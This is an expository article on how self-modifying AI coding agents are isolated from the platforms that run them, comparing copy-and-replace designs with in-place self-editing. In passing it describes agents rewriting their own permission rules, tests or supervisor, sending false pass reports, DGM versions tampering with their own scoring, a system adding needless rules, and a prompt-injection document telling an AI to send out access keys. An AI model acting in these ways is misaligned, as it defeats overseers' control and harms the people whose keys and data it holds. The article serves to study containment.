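# Why AI coding agents should not develop on the platform instance that runs them, and how changes to their own infrastructure are isolated

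## What it means for a coding agent to work on its own platform

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and tests, and uses the results to choose its next step. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. Because a coding agent is itself software, people can ask it to change its own code. It can then edit either the running copy of the program or a separate copy that takes over later.

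Such requests are easy to confuse with the agent's ordinary work. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey by Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), separates the two by whether the change to the agent carries over into later tasks. An agent that repairs a customer's website changes the product of its work, but it changes itself if it modifies its own memory, tools or control code and then uses the modified version for later tasks. A mistake in the agent can affect every later job until somebody finds it, whereas a mistake in the website affects only that website.

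### The parts of an agent

The model is the trained neural network that takes in text and produces text. Its weights, the numbers learned in training, stay fixed in all the systems discussed here, so an agent that "improves itself" changes its harness, the program around the model. The harness builds the model's input, runs the commands the model outputs, keeps memory between sessions and routes messages.

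*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) represents a single agent run as τ ∼ Run(M, H, E), where a model M works under a harness H in a task environment E, and τ is the record of what happened. A separate assessment J turns the record into a score, y = J(τ). In this notation, self-improvement means replacing H while M stays the same.

The host platform runs the harness from outside. It includes the machine, the stored credentials (passwords and access keys), the permission rules and the supervisor, a separate process that starts, stops, checks and replaces the agent. Authors draw the line between harness and platform in different places. Wei and colleagues, for instance, list sandboxes, permissions and approvals among the functions of the harness. Whether the agent's process can write to a component matters more for safety than what the component is called. A permission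 rule is in effect part of the harness if it is in a settings file that the agent can edit, but part of the platform if the operating system enforces it and the agent has no access to it.

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and processes a program can reach. An image is a fixed package containing a program and the files it needs, and a container is a running copy started from an image. One image can start many containers, which are all identical at first.

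For example, a company might rent one server for its agent. A supervisor runs on the server, where the permission rules and the company's access keys are also stored. The supervisor has started a container from image 41, and the harness runs inside it. This copy of the harness is the running instance, which answers employees on the office chat. When an employee writes, the harness adds the relevant notes and history to the message and sends everything to the model, which often runs on another company's computers. The harness then carries out the model's commands in a sandbox. The user state consists of past conversations, memory, credentials and settings. It is stored on a separate disk attached to the container and must survive when image 42 replaces image 41. The harness's source code is in a repository elsewhere, and editing it doesn't affect the office chat until someone builds a new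 image and starts a container from it.

### What an agent can change

The mildest changes are to the agent's notes, its prompts (standing instructions to the model) and its skills (written procedures that the agent loads when a task calls for them). This text has an effect only if the model reads it and acts on it, whereas harness code runs whether or not the model reads it. Wei and colleagues make roughly this distinction between revisions of "interpreted state" and executable revisions. Zhou and colleagues add that the deeper a change goes into the agent, the riskier it is, because it can influence more decisions and its effects are harder to trace or reverse.

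An agent might also change the host platform's permission rules and supervisor. These differ from notes and harness code because they control both. The permission rules determine which notes and source files the agent may write to, and the supervisor determines which version of the harness runs and whether an earlier one can be restored. If the agent writes a bad note or bad harness code, the rules and supervisor remain intact, so a person or program outside the agent can use them to undo the damage. An agent that can rewrite the permission rules can give itself access to everything else, and if it can rewrite the supervisor, it can also remove the means of undoing its changes.

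The same reasoning applies to whatever scores the agent. In Wei and colleagues' scheme, a new version may revise its own internal checks but not the final assessment J, since a better score would otherwise prove nothing. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a research agent that edits its own harness, says such a system "needs containment that does not rely on the model's cooperation". The agent's builders therefore keep the scoring programs and credentials out of the containers where it works.

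### One repair, done two ways

Suppose the office agent has a bug in its message router, the part of the harness that matches each incoming message to a conversation and sends the reply to the right person. When two employees write within the same second, one of them sometimes gets the other's answer. An employee asks the agent to fix this. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that routing happens in code, so edits to skills, prompts or memory cannot fix a fault there. The agent therefore has to change its harness.

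Suppose the agent fixes a bug in the router by editing the live files. It opens the router's source file in the directory it is running from, changes a dozen lines, perhaps runs a few tests, and restarts itself to load the new code. The restart ends the process that ordered it. If the new router works, the agent is back within seconds, picks up the saved conversation and reports that the bug is gone.

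If the edit contains an error that keeps the program from starting, the agent cannot run to read the error message. A basic supervisor that restarts crashed programs is little help, because it will load the same faulty file again. The agent may also start normally but with a router that drops incoming messages, so the employee who wants to write "undo that" cannot reach it. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) uses the term fate-sharing for this condition, in which one fault can disable both the agent and the logic needed to repair it.

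If the agent instead edits a copy of the source code in a sandbox, the running instance keeps using the old router. This prevents half-finished edits from reaching users, which can happen when the agent edits live files because some programs load parts of their code only when needed. However, the employees keep getting each other's answers until the new version is ready.

A build step turns the edited source into image 42, and the tests run in a temporary container started from that image, so they check the same image that will serve the office if it passes. The container has no access to the user state or the office chat, so a test cannot send a stray message to a real employee. It also receives no real traffic, so the tests may miss a fault that appears only when thirty people write at once. Tests on the live installation run with whatever data and access keys are there, which makes them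 more realistic but also more dangerous.

Then somebody has to put the new version into service, a step known as promotion. With live editing, the restart command promotes the change, so the agent that wrote it also decides that it is good enough. With a copy, image 42 is only a candidate until it passes a gate, which may be a set of tests, a person's approval or both. But if the agent controls the gate, for example because it can edit the tests or send the supervisor a false report that they passed, it is again judging its own work.

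After promotion, the supervisor stops the old container, attaches the user-state disk to a new one started from image 42, and checks that the new instance responds. If it does not, the supervisor starts image 41 again. After a live edit, the earlier version of the router survives only if the agent saved a copy, and a person or a still-working program has to restore it.

User state can cause problems with either approach. Suppose the new router also stores conversations in a new format that the old router cannot read. Rolling back to image 41 would then restore the old program, but it could not read anything employees wrote while the new router was running.

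### The same choice in ordinary software

Long before coding agents existed, engineers who ran online services had to choose between in-place changes and replacement. An in-place change edits the files or memory of a running program. Replacement means stopping the old version and starting a separately built one. Rollback means returning to an earlier version, usually the last one known to work.

An immutable server is one that nobody modifies once it is in service. Any update means building a new server and discarding the old one. *Immutable Server* (2013), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, explains that "any change to a running system introduces risk". Servers that staff repeatedly adjust also drift away from their documented configuration, until nobody can say exactly what is running. According to the article, data worth keeping has to be stored outside the disposable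 server, a condition that matters for agents too.

A blue-green release uses two production environments that are as alike as possible. One serves users while engineers prepare the new version in the other. They then redirect all traffic to the new version, and switch it back if something goes wrong. *Blue Green Deployment* (2010), on the same website, warns that switching back does not settle what happens to transactions that arrived while the new version was live, and that changes to a database's structure need separate handling. In a canary release, engineers send a small number of customers to the new version and watch it closely before sending the rest. AWS's *REL08-BP04 Deploy using immutable infrastructure* (2022), guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends either method for servers that nobody modifies in place.

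These practices only partly suit an agent. A canary release needs many users to split between the old and new versions, but the office agent is a single instance with one set of conversations. Cai and colleagues rejected both blue-green and canary release for their system for similar reasons, and settled for stopping one container and starting another.

The larger difference is that a coding agent may disable the only one working on the problem, itself, when it breaks its own running instance. An engineer who breaks a web server by editing it in place can still log in and repair it.

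### Why the question has become practical

Agents now write a large share of the code at the companies that build them. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code's research preview in February 2025. The post includes no outside confirmation of these figures, which count lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers the count conservative because its tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines are also machine-generated. It also acknowledges that lines of code measure quantity over quality.

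The share is higher still for Claude Code itself. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026), a *Fortune* report, cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026), a security study of agents that modify themselves, cites that report and adds that humans review the code. Nolan's article does not mention the review, but Anthropic's post describes engineers as directing and reviewing what Claude writes.

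In these accounts, the agent proposes changes to a shared codebase from which later versions come, which is much closer to replacement than to in-place change. None describes a running copy of Claude Code that rewrites itself while it serves a user. However, this arrangement depends on people, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code grows. If reviewers cannot keep up, more of the checking falls to the automated gate and the supervisor.

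Agents that change themselves with less human involvement are also starting to be used outside the laboratory. Zhou and colleagues found that practical systems tend to change editable harnesses and parts that people can inspect, such as memory and skills.

Designers differ on how far an agent should change itself. Some have the agent develop a new version on a copy that later replaces the original, as in MOSS and in experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system that produces successive versions of a coding agent. Others, as in Exo, let the running agent edit itself except for a core it cannot write to. The most cautious let the agent change only its notes, prompts and skills. The choice depends on four disputed questions: whether an agent can recover from a faulty change to itself, whether it can alter the tests and permissions that govern it, whether checks before release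 catch a harmful version, and whether the separation between agent and platform holds in practice.

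## The case for building a new version on a copy and replacing the old one

Several independent reasons support developing on a copy, so an objection to one does not weaken the others.

### What a copy protects

Agents often make themselves worse when they try to improve, and working on a copy keeps those attempts away from users. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) describes a pipeline that repeatedly revises an agent's prompts, code and tools, with a gate that accepts or rejects each revision. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, the gate rejected 42% of the candidates. An agent editing its live files would have put all of those versions into service. A copy also leaves the running instance intact if a candidate cannot start. Zhang concedes that the extra runs and checks take more computing and time than letting an agent revise itself directly.

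A copy also lets engineers release exactly what they tested. *Immutable Server* recommends building each version of a program once and running that build everywhere, since any change made after the tests is untested. Suppose the office agent is repairing its router in the live directory and installs a software library for an idea it later drops. The library stays on the machine, and the finished router happens to use it. The tests pass, and the fault appears only months later, when somebody sets up the agent on a new machine. If the agent had built image 42 from its source code and listed dependencies, the missing library would have caused an error in the test container.

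This is true of the program but less true of the agent as a whole, because an agent's behaviour depends heavily on memory and settings stored outside the image. A router that works in an empty container may still fail once the supervisor attaches eight months of conversations. *Immutable Server* advises engineers to minimise the settings that differ between servers and to test changes to them where they can. This advice is hard to follow for an agent whose memory changes every day.

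Replacement also makes it clear which version is in service. *Phoenix Server*, another article on Martin Fowler's website, recommends rebuilding servers regularly to prevent the drift that repeated adjustments cause. An agent that can edit itself several times a day could drift faster than a server maintained by administrators. The record of each version also has to cover more than code. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, lists prompts, images, tools, permissions and approval policies among the things engineers may need to identify in a release. Zhou and colleagues add the evidence that prompted a change and the conditions of its tests, which make it easier to diagnose later faults.

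An agent that edits live files can also keep records by saving every change in a version-control system, so that anyone can restore the earlier source code. But version control would normally miss the libraries the agent installed and the stray files it left behind, while an image would include both. Replacement therefore gives a more complete record, though its advantage is smaller if the live-editing agent is careful.

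### Who decides, and who restarts the agent

Even with a complete record of versions, someone or something has to judge whether each version is good. According to the same survey, Cerebrum distributes agents packaged with their dependencies and version history but has no formal process for vetting uploads. Zhang argues that the agent should not make this judgment itself. In his view, software improves because developers collect logs, run tests, and release only what passes, and rarely because a program reflects on itself.

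AgentDevel follows this view closely. Claude Code diagnoses the agent's failures and writes one candidate per round, and Zhang keeps this tooling fixed while the agent under development changes. Where no automatic test exists, a separate model judges the agent's work from a record of what the agent did, without access to the agent's prompts or code.

The gate compares the old and new versions case by case. Its main measure is the regression rate, the share of previously passing cases that now fail:

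ρ = (cases that passed before and fail now) / (cases that passed before)

On StableToolBench, a benchmark of tool use, the third candidate fixed 42 cases and broke 28. That was a net gain of 14 cases, so an agent that looked only at the average score would have kept it. Its regression rate was 4.0%, and the gate rejected it. The first candidate, which the gate accepted, had fixed 38 cases and broken 4.

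When Zhang removed the gate in a test on WebArena, the regression rate rose from 3.1% to 14.8%, and the pipeline released four updates that exceeded a preset limit on regressions, compared with none when the gate was in place. This is weaker evidence for the gate than it appears, because Zhang counted regressions on the same development tasks that the gate used to reject candidates, which made a lower count almost certain. On tasks held back until the end, the agent developed without the gate scored slightly higher than the one developed with it (35.0% versus 34.2%).

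Another of his comparisons bears more directly on whether the judge should be separate. When the judging model had access to the agent's prompts and code, success on the development tasks rose from 78.5% to 83.5%, but success on the held-back tasks fell from 34.2% to 32.5%. Zhang attributes this to the judge's access leading to changes that suit the development tasks too closely. The results are consistent with that explanation, though the drop is small and he gives only one figure for each setting.

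An outside gate also acts earlier than rollback. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), a study of long-lived robot systems, compares the two. With rollback alone, every candidate goes into service, and the system restores the previous version if performance falls more than 15% below its recent median. With a gate, the system rejected before deployment all twelve candidates that the experimenters had deliberately spoiled. The experimenters already expected this result from their calibration, so it was not a hard test. The timing still matters for an agent that can send email or delete files, because restoring the old version does not undo those actions.

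The last reason concerns how restarts work, and it applies even to an agent that never makes mistakes. Cai and colleagues point out that a process cannot start a new container after it has exited, so something outside the agent has to complete the switch from image 41 to image 42. A program can have the operating system load new code in its place, but if the new code fails to start, the old program is already gone. The agent therefore needs an outside supervisor, but it doesn't follow that the agent must work on a copy, since a supervisor could equally well restart an agent that edits its own files.

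### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor

The research practice of developing agents on copies goes back largely to the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which used copies mainly to search for better agents (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Darwin Gödel Machine*). It is named after the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. The DGM tests its changes instead of proving that they are beneficial.

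The search starts from one simple coding agent with two tools, a command line and a file editor. In each round, a control program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero. The parent examines the logs of its own test runs and proposes a feature it lacks. It writes that feature into a copy of its code, which becomes a new agent, the child. The parent stays in the archive unchanged.

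The child runs in a sandbox, where it first attempts 10 programming tasks to show that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems from GitHub, a child attempts 200 tasks in total if it solves over 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the two best agents so far. Every child that compiles and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Agents cannot modify the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive.

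Over 80 rounds in about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout, so the gain came from changes to the harness, such as finer control over file edits and a step that compares several attempted solutions. The score is now dated. By August 2026, researchers working on a successor to the DGM had a starting agent that ran on a fairly small Qwen model and scored 68.3% on a 60-task subset before it modified itself.

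In one of the DGM's control experiments, the system kept only the latest agent that could still edit code and always built on that one. It did worse than the full DGM, which keeps old versions in an archive, because a poor change made every later improvement harder. In the full run, the best agent's ancestors included two versions that had scored below their own parents. The archive also served as an audit trail. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, one of the institutions behind the work, it helped the researchers catch versions that had tampered with their own scoring.

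However, the researchers never put any of these agents to work in a real development environment, so there were no users to interrupt, no conversations to preserve, and no need for one version to take over from another while people waited. The DGM shows that an agent can improve by writing successors to itself, but it offers little evidence about replacing an agent that is in use.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the DGM. A DGM agent changes itself after studying a single failure. An agent in the newer system can also compare its attempts at several tasks, or compare its attempt with that of an agent from another line of descent. On 60 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 50.8% to 93.2%. It reached only 74.6% without the comparison between lines of descent. If that result holds up, old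 versions are useful for more than rollback, because their records help explain what a newer version is doing wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could afford few independent runs.

Their safety arrangements follow the DGM's and are, if anything, stricter. The agents modify and test themselves in isolated containers, where they can read the host's files but not write to them. The containers have no network access, whereas the DGM's agents had limited access. Liu and colleagues justify the isolation by noting that when agents modify themselves, a mistaken or malicious edit can persist in every later descendant.

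The paper calls for "a fresh review of the execution boundary", meaning the limits on what the agent can reach, before anyone uses such an agent outside the laboratory. It warns that access to production systems, outside services or writable storage beyond the container could let unwanted changes spread in ways that are hard to trace or reverse. An office agent needs all three for its ordinary work. Its builders can impose the laboratory's restrictions on a candidate during testing, but must lift some of them when the candidate goes into service.

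### How MOSS turns a complaint into a candidate

MOSS, which Cai and colleagues published in May 2026, applies the practice to an agent with users. They built it around OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through chat services such as Slack and Discord. OpenClaw runs in one main container, and a supervisor runs on the host.

The process starts with failures in everyday use. A scheduled job scans recent conversations, splits them into chunks, scores each chunk on how well the agent did what was needed, and keeps the weak ones. When a user complains, the agent can also flag the conversation for the same scan. MOSS collects each conversation's failures in a separate batch, which it closes at eight chunks by default. The repair then targets that batch. Cai and colleagues chose this over the DGM's broader search because there are too many possible useless changes in a large production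 codebase, and because users want the specific problem they met fixed.

Before changing anything, MOSS scores the original transcripts on four to seven points per task, rating each point as strong, adequate, weak or missing. These points stay fixed for the rest of the repair, so later versions can't pass by being scored on easier ones. MOSS then goes through seven stages, calling an external coding tool such as Claude Code or Codex at each one.

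In the Locate stage, the tool reads the failures and writes a diagnosis without suggesting a fix. Plan identifies the cause and specifies which files to change. Plan-Review can send the plan back as misdirected or too narrow. Implement writes the code as a single recorded change, and Code-Review compares that change with the plan. If Code-Review rejects the code, MOSS restores the source files to their earlier state before the next attempt.

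MOSS then builds a candidate image and starts several short-lived containers from it, which Cai and colleagues call trial workers. In each one, the new version of the agent retries the failed tasks several times to expose intermittent faults. The trial workers cannot access the user state and run on isolated networks. Running the candidate can reveal timing faults and bad interactions between components that reviewers would miss when reading the code.

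In the Task-Evaluate stage, the tool scores the new transcripts on the same points as before, and in the Verdict stage it compares the results. There are four possible outcomes: the failures are fixed, more work is needed, the model isn't capable enough, or no change within the present harness would help. If more work is needed, MOSS returns to the Locate stage with the new results. But if several rounds bring no further improvement, MOSS treats the best result so far as "converged", its term for a successful repair. A candidate can therefore be ready for release while some of the original failures remain.

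This makes the user's decision more important. MOSS sends a message in the ordinary chat when a new version is ready, and the user can ask to see the plans, code changes, build logs and scores. The supervisor stops the old container and starts the new one only after the user agrees, and it rolls back if the new one fails its health checks.

MOSS departs here from the principle that the decision should lie outside the agent. The program that manages the stages and verdicts runs in the same container as the agent. The user normally consents by telling the agent, which then issues the release command through its own command line. An agent that misunderstood the user or had been manipulated could issue the command without consent. Cai and colleagues do not describe a step in which the supervisor confirms the decision with the user.

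### What the MOSS test measured

Cai and colleagues tested MOSS on an OpenClaw agent running on the model DeepSeek V3.2. They gave it two office tasks from a benchmark, each in a Chinese and an English version. One was to check support tickets against promised response times, and the other was to find out why warehouse restocking orders were failing. The agent tended to return partial answers, listing only some of the tickets or losing track of which stock belonged to which order.

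MOSS traced the problem to how the harness handled tool results. The agent often combined several lookups in one shell command, and the harness returned the merged output without showing which result belonged to which lookup. The repair added 177 lines and removed one across three files. It made the harness attach a hint to results that covered several items and block combined commands so that the agent would run each lookup separately.

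| Task | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Response times, Chinese | 0.3273 | 0.5330 |
| Response times, English | 0.2527 | 0.5453 |
| Restocking, Chinese | 0.2213 | 0.4567 |
| Restocking, English | 0.2090 | 0.9049 |
| Mean | 0.2526 | 0.6100 |

Scores run from 0 to 1, and the pass mark is 0.75. Nearly half of the total gain came from the English restocking task, the only one whose average reached the pass mark. The Chinese version improved about a third as much. With three trials per task, chance could account for part of that gap.

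MOSS was tested on the same four tasks whose failures it had set out to repair, so a repair that helped these tasks but harmed others would have received the same score. Cai and colleagues report no results on other tasks, so it is unclear whether the block on combined commands interferes with jobs where such commands worked well. They ran only one repair cycle. The system also gave the user's consent automatically, so the test did not cover user consent, the safeguard that matters most when a candidate is only partly fixed.

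The scores are also weak evidence for separation itself. They measure the quality of the 177 lines, which would presumably have raised the scores just as much if the agent had written them into its live files. The run supports the case for a copy by showing that the procedure works on a large, production-grade agent, from diagnosis through the trial containers to the replacement. Cai and colleagues did not compare the procedure with live editing, which would have required counting how often each method interrupted service or let a faulty version reach users.

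### The editor on the host

MOSS has a weakness that none of these measurements would reveal. The coding tool that writes the change runs directly on the host, with a shell and network access. Cai and colleagues explain that editing needs the command environment, connections and directories that only the host has. They say the tool works within the scope it is given, but they do not describe a container or similar barrier around it. The same host runs the supervisor and holds the user-state disk.

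The strictest isolation covers only one of the two programs that need it. A trial worker runs the finished candidate with no user data and an isolated network, while the tool that wrote the candidate is less restricted. Working on a copy protects the running instance from the tool's edits but doesn't protect the host from the tool itself. If the tool ran a destructive command by mistake, it could damage the supervisor or the stored conversations before there was any candidate to test.

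The tool's input makes this worse because it can contain prompt injection. Suppose a customer sends the office a document with a hidden line telling any AI system that reads it to copy the company's access keys to an outside address. The office agent ignores the instruction but handles the document badly, and the employee complains. The conversation goes into the batch of failures, and the Locate stage passes it to a coding tool that has a shell on the machine where the keys are stored.

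The builders could avoid much of this by running the tool in its own container, with a copy of the source code and a connection only to the model provider. The supervisor would then collect the finished change. The DGM and the Mendel Gödel Machine both keep the editing agent in a sandbox, though their agents are much smaller than OpenClaw. A confined editor could still write a harmful candidate, but the candidate would have to pass the trials and get the user's approval before it reached anyone.

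## The case for letting a running agent edit itself around a protected core

Building on a copy works well if somebody can test the modified copy properly before it goes into service. Krentsel and colleagues, who built Exo, argue that such testing is often impossible or too expensive, so an agent should be able to change its harness during a task. They still prevent the agent from editing a protected core, because a faulty edit there could stop the agent from running or erase its records of what went wrong.

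### What waiting for a test costs

A useful test set needs representative tasks, the correct outcomes, and a realistic simulation of the agent's working environment. Many teams lack one. Krentsel and colleagues cite a 2025 study of agents in production by Pan and colleagues, in which 75% of the teams interviewed evaluated their agents without a benchmark set. Test sets also go out of date as services and users' needs change, and an agent tuned to an old one may improve at tasks that no longer come up. MOSS partly avoids this problem by retrying the tasks that users complained about, but some tasks, such as handling a network failure that has since ended, are hard to recreate.

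Long tasks make testing more expensive. Trying five candidates on a week-long job means paying for five weeks of work, and the results arrive late even if the agent's mistake was obvious on the first morning.

Meanwhile, the agent has to keep working with a harness that it may already know is poor. Suppose the office agent spends a night tracing a fault in the company's payment system, and every call to its log tool returns thousands of irrelevant lines. The agent can write a note that these lines are useless, but the harness will keep including them in the model's input, and the company will keep paying for the model to process them. If the agent could edit the harness, it could filter out the lines after the first hour.

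Some outside evidence suggests that harnesses tuned in advance do not carry over well to new work. Zhou and colleagues cite a comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in which automatically revised harnesses did not consistently beat simpler methods with the same budget and generalised poorly to unfamiliar tasks.

Zhou and colleagues also give a reason to wait. Evidence from one unfinished task is incomplete and all comes from the same line of work, so an agent can mistake a local quirk for a general rule. They describe an experiment in which an AI system that proposed harness changes added a rule against a failure that had never happened. It did so in 15 of 60 runs, when harmless input looked like a familiar kind of violation. The system could only add rules, so the needless one stayed. Zhou and colleagues think early adoption suits changes that are narrow and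 easy to reverse, but Exo allows much broader changes.

### Why the agent can do its own tuning

Krentsel and colleagues compare the usual arrangement to adaptive control, a branch of engineering in which a controller runs a process while a separate optimiser monitors the results and adjusts the controller. A factory controller cannot take over the optimiser's job, because opening and closing valves does not help it rewrite its own program. A coding agent can, because its harness consists of files it can read, and changing them takes the same reading, editing and testing as its ordinary work. The agent can therefore consider improving the log tool as a possible next step and weigh it against continuing the task.

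The same editable files contain the rules for when and how the agent improves itself. An agent might start by reviewing its tools after every task, find that this wastes money, and rewrite the rule to require a review only when costs rise. The Darwin Gödel Machine did not allow this kind of change because its agents could not modify the process that selected them.

An agent that tunes itself also has to know how much its behavior costs. Exo therefore records the price of every model call and how much of the input the model provider could reuse from an earlier call at a discount. Without the second figure, the agent could easily misjudge an edit, because one that shortens the input may still raise the bill if it changes the opening lines and so prevents the reuse of everything after them.

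### What Exo protects

Exo takes its main idea from the exokernel, a 1990s operating-system design in which the protected part does as little as possible and leaves decisions to the programs above it. Krentsel and colleagues call the editable part of the harness the policy. It covers the prompts, the tools, the choice of what goes into the model's input, memory retrieval, and connections to outside services such as office chat. The protected part stores the agent's history, earlier versions of its memory and files, and its credentials. It also controls access to the sandbox and contains Exo's gate, called the guardian.

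They describe the whole system at step t as a state with three parts:

sₜ = (dₜ, eₜ, πₜ)

Here dₜ is the durable data, such as history and memory; eₜ is the sandbox, with its files and running processes; and πₜ is the version of the policy now in force. The agent chooses an operation aₜ, which may be an ordinary action or a request to replace the policy, and the protected mechanism K carries it out:

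sₜ₊₁ = K(sₜ, aₜ)

Two rules, which they call contracts, limit what K may do. The storage contract concerns the history, written H(d), which contains every message, tool call, result and change of policy:

H(dₜ) ⪯ H(dₜ₊₁)

The symbol ⪯ means that the new history begins with the old one, so the agent can add to its history but cannot rewrite or delete it. Memory and other files can change, but K keeps their earlier versions.

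The replacement contract concerns a candidate policy π′, and G stands for the guardian:

πₜ₊₁ = π′ if G(sₜ, π′) = 1, and πₜ otherwise

The agent can write any candidate policy, including one that would crash, but the candidate takes effect only if the guardian returns 1. Otherwise the old policy stays in effect.

Krentsel and colleagues prove by induction that these protections survive any number of edits. If the history is intact at the start and no permitted operation damages it, it stays intact whatever the agent writes. Likewise, if the starting version of the policy has some property and the guardian accepts only candidates that have it, every version has that property when it goes into service.

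The proof is sound but depends on two conditions. The agent must be able to reach the storage and the guardian only through K, and Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge that their own development configuration, where much is writable, does not enforce this. The guarantee about policies is also only as strong as the property the guardian checks. By default, the guardian checks only that the candidate builds, which is little evidence of how it will behave.

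The protected core makes few decisions, but it is not small. Exo's core runtime, which includes the protected mechanisms, has about 20,000 lines of code, while the policy that an agent starts with has about 1,000. The agent cannot repair a bug in the core, so someone has to release a new version from outside. Most of the code in a system like Exo therefore still has to be replaced in the ordinary way.

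### One self-edit, step by step

In one of Exo's tests, the agent had to train all of a character's combat skills to their maximum in an imitation of the online game RuneScape. At first the model chose every attack. The agent then wrote a tool called train_combat, which carried out a batch of attacks and reported the experience gained. After the tool repeatedly failed to attack a target, the agent decided to revise it.

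The policy's source code appears in the agent's sandbox as ordinary files. The agent edited the tool's file so that the tool would skip targets that did not respond and retreat earlier. Editing the file does not change the running program, so the agent has to request the new version through a special tool. The guardian, which runs separately from the policy, then builds that version. If the build fails, the old policy keeps running and the failed attempt is recorded in the history. If it succeeds, the new policy takes over with the same history and sandbox, and the agent returns to the fight it was in.

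The agent made 16 such edits during the run. A later tool picked the weakest combat skill below its maximum, trained it for three minutes, and stopped if the character's health ran low. Another edit changed the model's input to include summaries of only the last four turns, leaving older strategy in stored memory. Together, these edits replaced many model calls with a few lines of code.

Exo can restore an earlier policy without rolling back the history or the sandbox, so an agent that returns to an earlier version of a tool keeps the record of why the newer one failed.

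### What Exo saved

Krentsel and colleagues compared Exo with Codex and with Pi, another coding agent, on three goals in the game. All three agents used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. Each agent attempted each goal twice, first from scratch and then on a new account, keeping what it had learned.

| Goal | Exo | Codex | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat, first run | $3.71 | $7.26 | $7.95 |
| Combat, repeat | $1.92 | $6.87 | $10.89 |
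| Crafting, first run | $2.99 | $3.90 | $3.41 |
| Crafting, repeat | $0.88 | $1.89 | $1.61 |
| Coins earned per dollar, first run | 332,000 | 231,000 | 148,000 |
| Coins earned per dollar, repeat | 334,000 | 265,000 | 210,000 |

In the combat run, Exo's early spending on tools paid off. After ten minutes Exo had spent about $0.31, compared with $0.12 for Codex and $0.16 for Pi, because it was building tools while they were already fighting. Pi's total spending passed Exo's after 25 minutes, and Codex's passed Exo's after 86.

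Every figure in the table comes from a single run, so luck could explain the smaller gaps. The agents also differ in many ways besides self-editing, and any of these could affect the cost. Exo was cheaper per coin, but Codex earned more coins in roughly eight hours. Multiplying coins per dollar by each agent's spending gives about 1.19 million coins for Codex in the first run and about 940,000 for Exo.

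The tests on AppWorld, a benchmark of requests involving everyday applications, are more informative because the comparison agent started with the same policy and lacked only the ability to edit it. Both agents used gpt-5.6-sol. They first worked through 50 scenarios, with a grade and a chance to reflect after each one, and then did 100 new variants of those scenarios without grades or reflection. Krentsel and colleagues repeated this three times. Both agents passed 96.9% of the new tasks, but Exo cost $0.141 per task and the comparison agent $0.359. Including the learning period, the total averaged $32.70 for Exo and $57.36 for the comparison agent.

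The saving came from fairly ordinary changes. Exo wrote a tool that fetched the documentation for several functions in one call, and moved its changing task list out of the standing prompt so the provider could reuse more of the input. The reusable share rose from 57.5% to 86.1%. In one of the three runs, Exo wrote many tools that suited only one scenario and spent more while learning, but its later tasks were still cheaper than the comparison agent's.

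The savings were smaller in two further tests. Exo learned from 21 faults in running computer services and then diagnosed 20 new ones at an average cost of $0.584, compared with $0.892 for the agent that could not edit itself. On 19 coding issues, which both agents attempted five times, Exo's cost per issue was 14% lower. Both agents resolved every issue, so this test could not show whether self-editing makes an agent more capable.

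Self-editing was not always worthwhile. When the goal in the game was to complete as many different quests as possible, Exo spent an average of $0.28 per quest point, compared with $0.24 for Codex and $0.21 for Pi, over three runs each. Each quest needed different steps, so Exo had little use for the tools it had built. On AppWorld with a weaker model, gpt-5-mini, the agent made few edits and never used its new tools on the later tasks. It spent $6.63 in total and passed 59%, compared with $6.73 and 55% without self-editing. Krentsel and colleagues conclude that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can benefit from self-editing.

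These results support self-editing in general more than self-editing during a task. In the AppWorld run that Krentsel and colleagues trace in detail, Exo revised its harness after each of the first three tasks. On the coding issues, all the changes they observed came between issues. In the repeat of the combat goal, Exo made no further changes. A system that develops on a copy could have made the same edits at the same moments and deployed them before the next task. The evidence for changing the harness during a task comes mainly from the first runs in the game. Krentsel and colleagues did not test an agent with a copy-and-replace design, so nobody knows how much Exo would save over one.

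### BOXBOX and the pit stop

A second system comes closer to making that comparison. *BOXBOX* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can interrupt a long task to work on its own harness. The system is named after the radio call that brings a Formula 1 driver in for repairs.

When the agent calls a tool named boxbox, a separate program called the kernel suspends the task. It saves the conversation and leaves the agent's terminal and project files in place. It then starts a review session, in which the same model reads the record of the task so far and decides whether the harness needs changing. The reviewer can edit any part of the harness but can only read the project's code.

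If the reviewer submits a change, the kernel checks that the new version loads, can run the task, and can take over the saved conversation. The old version keeps control of the terminal until the new one has successfully imported a copy of the state. Tan and colleagues call this hot reloading, because the agent's program changes while its working environment keeps running. If any step fails, the old version continues. After a switch, the new version remains provisional until the agent next requests a review. If the new version crashes before then, the kernel restores the last confirmed version and starts a review of the fault.

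Tan and colleagues tested BOXBOX on 50 tasks. Each task gave the agent four hours to make a real piece of software run faster. The score was the speed-up over the original program, and an incorrect program scored zero. A separate judge measured the score in another container, where the agent could not reach the test code. All the methods used GPT-5.6 Luna and ran three times on each task.

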